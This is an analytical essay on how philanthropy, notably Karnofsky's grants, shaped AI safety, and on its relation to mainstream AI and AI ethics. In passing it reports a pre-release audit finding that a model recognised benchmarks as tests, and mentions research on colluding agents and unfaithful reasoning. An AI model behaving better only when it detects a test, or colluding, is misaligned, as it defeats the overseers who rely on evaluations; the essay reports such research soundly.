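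Still, Karnofsky didn't justify the grants this way. In 2011 some of the institute's supporters told him that even an infinitesimal chance of success made it worth funding. He rejected that as a "Pascal's Mugging", an argument in which a vast promised reward outweighs any doubt that it will come, and the institute's staff agreed with him. He wanted a credible team and a workable approach as well as an enormous goal. Coefficient Giving likewise says that formal cost-effectiveness analysis is less informative for individual grants to reduce catastrophic risks, and that it relies more on intermediate goals and qualitative comparison. So the illustration shows the weakness of a common longtermist argument better than it shows how the funder chose its grants. That weakness may be why the funder wanted other reasons for making them.

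### A lapse into speculation?

Many effective altruist organisations shifted their focus from global poverty towards AI risk. Taillandier and colleagues cite critics who think that a movement that had promised to follow the evidence gave in to speculation about the future. These critics are the philosopher Amia Srinivasan, writing in 2015, and Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods, in their 2021 book *Calamity Theory*.

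Taillandier and her co-authors instead see two competing ideals of giving within the movement. In the decentralised ideal, any donor with the right tools can judge causes independently, and bold bets on technology bring radical change. In the technocratic ideal, trained experts measure and rank causes, and technology brings steady moral progress. Taillandier and her co-authors trace the turn to AI to a struggle between conflicting moral and economic expectations. Their interviews do show conflict. For example, a researcher at Open Philanthropy described "a little bit of a disconnect" between the leaders, who had become more interested in existential risk, and the rest of the community.

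A split between leaders and members could happen under either ideal, so it isn't quite the conflict the authors describe. It also doesn't answer the critics, because the leaders of a divided movement can still be wrong. Karnofsky's own account supports part of the critics' case. He says he came to put less weight on metrics and on "feedback loops", meaning repeated chances to try something, see how it goes and adjust.

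Karnofsky did so because, when he read about the history of philanthropy and science, he found more successes than he had expected from people who reasoned from sparse facts. He gives the example of Jeremy Bentham, who used simple logic to reach views on slavery and women's rights that were far ahead of his time. But Karnofsky thought it unwise to back an idea just because it seemed logical and had no obvious flaws, and he thought people with little time to investigate could reasonably prefer GiveWell's top charities. The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, has defended longtermism on different grounds. Taillandier and colleagues quote him as saying that it is "compatible with any empirical view" about how best to improve the long-run future. That is true, but this defense separates longtermism from AI safety, which then needs evidence of its own.

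Famous successes are weak evidence for speculative giving, because the failures are harder to find. Karnofsky considered this problem but thought it didn't explain everything he saw. Wildeford (2016), in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, offered $1,500 to anyone who would study the question. He was sympathetic to GiveWell's more measurable approach, so doubts also came from inside the movement.

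Other critics make nearly the opposite complaint. In *Against ‘Effective Altruism’*, the philosopher Alice Crary sets out the charge of "measurability bias", that the movement favours simple interventions with quick, countable results over changes to the institutions that cause suffering. This charge fits bed nets much better than AI safety, where hardly any results could be counted. Crary's point about power applies more easily to AI safety. She argues that in animal advocacy the movement's ratings make some organisations successful and partly defund others, and that people are slow to object for fear of losing money. The same could happen in any small field with one dominant funder, even if that funder has good judgement.

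A decade later, the bet on AI's importance looks good. Karnofsky left the funder in April 2024 and now works at the AI company Anthropic. According to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he believes that safety work, once mostly theory and persuasion, now includes many concrete projects with clear goals. If he is right, some of the feedback he once found lacking is now available. But the grants were meant to make AI less dangerous, and being right about AI's importance doesn't show that they did.

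### What the grants changed

Taillandier and colleagues don't measure how much the money changed research. That would require comparing people or projects that won grants with similar ones that narrowly missed them, or tracing what funded researchers would otherwise have worked on. The interviews can't show this either. They are anonymous, so readers can't judge how well placed a speaker was to know, and the 46 from Taillandier's original study ended in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. They are still good evidence of how people in the movement explained themselves at the time.

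Coefficient Giving claims that from 2015 it "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security". Its critics would mostly agree about the size of its influence, though they deplore it, but both sides have something to gain from making the funder look powerful. Russell, for example, held his opinion before he received the funder's money. He was already on the advisory board of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk by February 2014, more than two years before the Berkeley grant gave him a center and students.

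The funder also kept supporting its older causes. Its funding through GiveWell for 2023 to 2025 came to $300 million, more in three years than the article's total for AI safety over eight. This supports the article's claim that the movement's priorities never simply shifted from causes like malaria to AI.

### Public money

Governments now pay for alignment research too. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, launched a fund of over £15 million (UK AISI, *Announcing the Alignment Project*, 2025). UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* later reported that the total had reached £27 million. The fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff shortlisted 101, and expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals. The 60 winners include economists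 at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives could help to control AI systems.

In 2015, Karnofsky could find no field with the relevant expertise. A public body can now assemble a panel of reviewers, so a few private donors no longer have to rely so heavily on their own judgement. The paper's description of how funding decisions happen therefore fits the years around 2016 better than the present.

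Some of the money is private. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are also partners. UK AISI doesn't name Coefficient Giving among the partners. Companies that build advanced AI are thus helping to pay for research on whether people can control it. This raises a question about the research's independence that the 2025 article, which focuses on philanthropists, barely discusses.

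Public funding may also strengthen the authors' larger claim, that philanthropists helped to turn a fringe concern into a recognised kind of expertise, but only if the state built on what philanthropists had paid for. Britain set up its Taskforce in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT had made AI a political subject everywhere, and ministers might have done so without any philanthropist's help. One way to test this would be to count how many of the Alignment Project's reviewers and grant-holders had earlier worked or trained on philanthropic money.

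## Where AI safety meets mainstream AI and AI ethics

Mainstream AI is university and company research that mainly aims to make AI systems more capable. When Karnofsky began funding AI safety, few people in mainstream AI worked on it, and those who considered doing so had to think about how it would affect their careers. Taillandier and colleagues interviewed two computer scientists who explained their choices in moral terms.

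One graduate student at first rejected effective altruists' case for AI safety because it conflicted with what he knew about machine learning. He changed his mind after thinking about population ethics, the branch of philosophy that asks how to value lives that people could create or prevent. He came to give more weight to the welfare of future people, and chose his research accordingly. He doesn't mention anyone answering his technical objection, so his change of mind is no evidence that the risk is real. It may still have been rational, since a small chance of disaster matters more if the stakes are larger.

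The other, a professor, had avoided what was then a "fringe" topic. He said he might work on it more if he were "a better person", but that he would then lose his funding and could support fewer students.

Two remarks are too few to show how common such reasons were, but people who worked at AI companies remember something similar. In *What just happened?*, Ngo (2026) recalls that DeepMind's technical safety team had trouble recruiting around 2018 and mostly hired people without a traditional background in machine learning. A commenter on his post, who worked in DeepMind's communications and policy group from 2018, says staff coached researchers to dismiss questions about existential risk as science-fiction alarmism, and that it took months of internal lobbying to change this. The commenter adds that the resistance came more from middle managers than from the top.

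### Remaking computer science from within

Stuart Russell instead describes AI safety as bringing basic engineering considerations into AI. Keeping a bridge up is part of building it, not a separate moral cause, and on this view someone who makes a machine more capable without making it do what people want has done half the job. Unlike the graduate student, an engineer who thinks this way wouldn't need a theory about future people before working on safety.

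Both accounts can be right, because Russell is talking about what AI research ought to include and the interviewees about what their colleagues rewarded. The gap between the two gave funders an opportunity, since a professor who avoids a topic because he would lose his grants can be offered a grant to work on it.

Taillandier and colleagues conclude that effective altruists wanted to reshape computer science by "remaking academic fields from within". A practical reason for working from within was that they lacked credentials. One interviewee said of the movement's leading advocates that "everybody is self-taught", and cited Yudkowsky, who dropped out of high school. In cultured meat, where effective altruists founded companies themselves, the founder of a start-up complained that these effective altruists had no relevant qualifications. The movement liked to challenge academic experts, but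 it also needed their standing, since that complaint is much harder to make about a Berkeley professor.

This is good evidence of what the funders wanted, but it doesn't show that they got it.

### What the AI companies took over

A chronology compiled in 2026 gives a rough idea of how the field has changed. It lists 323 documented events from 2005 to June 2026, including foundings, grants, papers and laws, sorted by year, organisation and line of research. The share of events in foundations and strategy, which includes the philosophy of global risks and the mathematics of idealised agents, fell from 67% in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026. The share in technical safety rose to about 60%.

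These percentages are less reliable than they look. The early period has only nine events, so 67% means six of them, and the compiler searched recent years much more thoroughly. Six per cent of the far larger recent total is also about six events, so much of the fall comes from newcomers outnumbering the theorists. Still, the direction is surely right. Bostrom's institute at Oxford closed in 2024, and that same year the Machine Intelligence Research Institute turned from technical research to communications and policy.

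Some of the newer work is no longer considered safety research. The best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's comparisons of answers. A keyword search for RLHF and related techniques returns 25 preprints from 2021 and 1,777 from 2025. Companies now routinely use such techniques to make chatbots.

Ngo, who worked on safety at DeepMind and then joined OpenAI in 2021, describes this as a failure. He says that the alignment community planned to advance alignment faster than capabilities but ended up contributing a great deal to capabilities. Around 2018, Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Jan Leike each had a proposal for supervising AI systems on tasks that people find hard to judge. In Irving's, two systems debate and a person decides who won. All three took up human feedback as a first step towards these more ambitious proposals,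 but Ngo thinks that the work more or less never got past that step.

Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, led OpenAI's effort to scale up its language models. One of his arguments was that alignment researchers needed a model good enough to discuss human values with. In 2021, several alignment researchers worked on WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. They reasoned that a model that could look things up would be more honest. One member of that team described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

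Ngo finds the same pattern elsewhere. Irving moved to DeepMind and in 2020 helped start its first large language model. He then led work on training a chatbot with human feedback. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, later said of this work, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." Anthropic's first paper presented a general language assistant as a laboratory for alignment, but the company first had to invent the assistant.

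Researchers disagree about how much human feedback contributed. OpenAI reported that raters preferred answers from a model trained with human feedback to answers from a model more than 100 times larger trained without it. The researcher Beth Barnes pointed out that the smaller model had probably learned to please those particular raters. Christiano thinks that training on examples of good conversations instead would have made ChatGPT about as influential.

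Some researchers also argued for going faster, because making the easy improvements now would leave fewer for a sudden and dangerous jump later. Ngo objects that people applied this argument to whichever part of AI they wanted to speed up, whether algorithms, investment or public awareness, and assumed that some other part would hold progress back. Once enough people reason this way about enough parts, no part is left to slow progress.

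Sam Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on supervising AI systems, replied in the comments. He says he would have made many of the same choices as Christiano, and agrees that he should change course if those choices made things worse. He also thinks the argument for going faster looks bad in retrospect. But he says Ngo counted the downsides of alignment research and assumed its benefits were close to zero.

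Marks thinks almost any progress on alignment will make AI products more valuable, because many of their most obvious faults are failures of alignment. If so, alignment research wasn't necessarily a mistake just because it helped companies sell chatbots. He also thinks things could be much worse, since current models could do a lot of damage but mostly don't, and they write out their reasoning in ordinary language, which people can monitor. He defends starting with human feedback because researchers can't tell whether debate adds anything to this simple method until they know how well it works alone.

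Ngo answered that much of what has gone well was luck, and that nobody can reliably work out what would have happened otherwise. But if that is true, he can't show that the research did more harm than good. He accepts this, and says he isn't confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world. He does show that people who gave safety as their reason kept choosing projects that a company interested only in capabilities would also have chosen, which should make anyone suspicious of that reason. His evidence about individual motives is weaker, since it rests largely on memory and private conversations, and he has retracted a claim that Amodei was unwilling to hold back an important paper on scaling.

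AI safety also influenced mainstream AI. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies each promised to publish a safety framework with risk thresholds. Companies also now use safety research when preparing models for release. When Anthropic audited its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release, it found that the model identified a benchmark as a test in 16% to 26% of cases. This matters because a model might behave better when it detects that it is being tested. An AI company would probably not have done either of these things in 2018, when DeepMind's own staff were calling the subject science fiction.

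AI safety has changed mainstream AI, and mainstream AI has absorbed a good part of AI safety. I think the absorption has gone further. Safety researchers gave the companies training methods and procedures, but the companies decide what to use the methods for, when a model is safe enough to release, and what outsiders can read. Marks says he publishes less than he used to, partly because some of his work would reveal how Anthropic trains its models and some of it makes the models more commercially valuable.

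Taillandier and colleagues emphasise academic computer science, but much of the remaking happened inside three companies. Philanthropy contributed to this too, through the $30 million for OpenAI, though the companies soon had far more money than any philanthropist had given them.

### Other questions about AI

As AI safety moved into AI companies, it took on some of the concerns of AI ethics. Anthropic wanted its early assistant to be "helpful, honest, and harmless". Ngo objects that Anthropic's main examples of harm included gender bias and calling mentally ill people "crazy", and he regards this as ideological control under the name of safety. Many AI ethicists would reply that a system that demeans people does real harm. But they also have reason to be dissatisfied, because a company can train a chatbot to be polite without giving anyone else a say in what it is for.

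Taillandier's chapter *AI in a Different Voice* (2023), about computers, learning and gender difference at MIT in the 1980s, describes an earlier attempt to ask such questions. Researchers there studied how children learned to program in Logo, a language in which they steer a "turtle" around a screen. Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at MIT, observed that some children planned a program from the top down, while others tried things out and rearranged them as they went. She argued that both approaches were legitimate, and that treating planning as the only proper one drove people, many of them girls, away from computers. The chapter's title echoes *In a Different Voice* (1982), in which the psychologist Carol Gilligan argued that theories of moral development had taken male reasoning as the norm.

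This report, not Taillandier's chapter, makes the comparison with AI safety. Russell and Turkle both criticise a standard idea of intelligence. Russell thinks AI researchers have given the rational machine the wrong kind of objective, and proposes a better one, whereas Turkle doubted that there was a single right way to think. A machine that did exactly what its owner wanted would go a long way towards solving Russell's problem, but it wouldn't address Turkle's.

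Schwerzmann and Campolo (2025), in *Desired behaviors*, make a more direct criticism of alignment. They trace the word through four uses in work on language models:

- a technical use in the modelling of sequences;
- the ethical evaluation of what a trained model produces;
- the use of further training to bring in values from outside and steer the model away from undesired behaviour;
- the philosophical debate about existential risk.

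Schwerzmann and Campolo argue that alignment bridges the gap between two kinds of norm, the "is" that a model picks up from statistical patterns in its data and the "ought" that developers then add. For example, a model trained on old job advertisements might learn that nurses are women, and developers might then train it not to assume so. Schwerzmann and Campolo think that this is basically an ethics of control, concerned with behaviour that developers didn't intend. They believe it weakens people's ability to make more substantive ethical judgments and political decisions about how to live with AI.

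Suppose a welfare office uses a chatbot to assess claims. An alignment researcher can test whether the chatbot follows the office's rules. But the rules may be cruel, and claimants may want the right to deal with a person. Making the chatbot more obedient won't settle either issue. If the office calls its chatbot "aligned", people may think someone has already dealt with the ethics.

I think this is right about what alignment leaves out, but it doesn't follow that alignment weakens anyone's judgment. Engineers who work on brakes don't stop a city from debating where cars should go. To show that alignment does more than leave questions out, one would need evidence that it takes attention, money or authority away from them. Alignment researchers can also reply that political decisions depend on their work. For example, if a parliament forbids the chatbot to consider a claimant's nationality,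 someone has to make sure the chatbot complies.

### How far apart are they?

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, found that the AI safety and AI ethics literatures are getting closer, which one might not expect if the focus on control were crowding out the concerns of AI ethics. They collected the titles and abstracts of 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences. Since AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, they took 1,780 safety papers from an earlier survey and from the work of 35 labs and some individual researchers.

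They then used a language model to turn each abstract into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The measure of similarity between two lists, A and B, is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (A · B) / (|A| × |B|)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The average similarity between safety and ethics papers has risen over the years, mostly because safety papers have become more like the average ethics paper.

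One of the two researchers also sorted the papers by hand, giving each up to three types of risk and of remedy. Some topics belonged almost entirely to one field. Ethics papers covered the lack of ways to challenge an automated decision, the environmental impact of AI, and its use in managing workers. Safety papers covered systems that improve themselves, AI agents that collude, and models whose written reasoning doesn't match what they are actually doing. But researchers in both fields worried about systems that nobody can explain, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, poor information about training data, and malicious use.

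AI safety and AI ethics overlap, but researchers in the two fields can study the same topic with different aims. Ethics researchers who study explanations often want a rejected loan applicant to know why she was rejected and what she could do about it. Safety researchers more often want to know what is going on inside the model so that they can monitor and control it, so an explanation that satisfies one group might be useless to the other.

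There are also reasons to be careful about the trend. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that AI writing tools may be making all scientific papers sound more alike. They left out blog posts, where much of the argument about AI safety takes place. They also compared research problems rather than communities, and two people can study the same benchmark without reading each other's work or agreeing about who should get a grant. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say that studying the communities would take sociological or anthropological research, which Taillandier does through interviews.

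Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's best argument for cooperation is that when researchers keep to their own field's panels and projects, they rediscover each other's ideas and miss problems that lie between the fields. They accept that confrontation can expose hidden assumptions and relations of power, as Gebru and Torres tried to do, but think it often turns into hostility and puts off newcomers. They would rather have researchers state where they disagree and work together on what they share.

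*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) more boldly proposes counting any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems as AI safety. Work on bias, misinformation and privacy would then belong to the field as much as work on extinction does. This conflicts with the habit of defining AI safety by catastrophic risks, and with the view, close to Russell's, that the field is a branch of safety engineering. The main argument for the proposal is that people should judge each attempt to reduce harm on its merits, whichever community it comes from.

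The best argument for a narrower definition is that catastrophic risks are easy to neglect. People who lose a job or a loan because of a biased program can complain, but the victims of a future disaster can't. A field devoted to those risks gives somebody the job of thinking about them. A funder also couldn't use the broad definition to choose between an audit of a recruitment program and a test for deception in advanced models. But under that definition, the two would at least compete for the same money, and reviewers would have to compare them.
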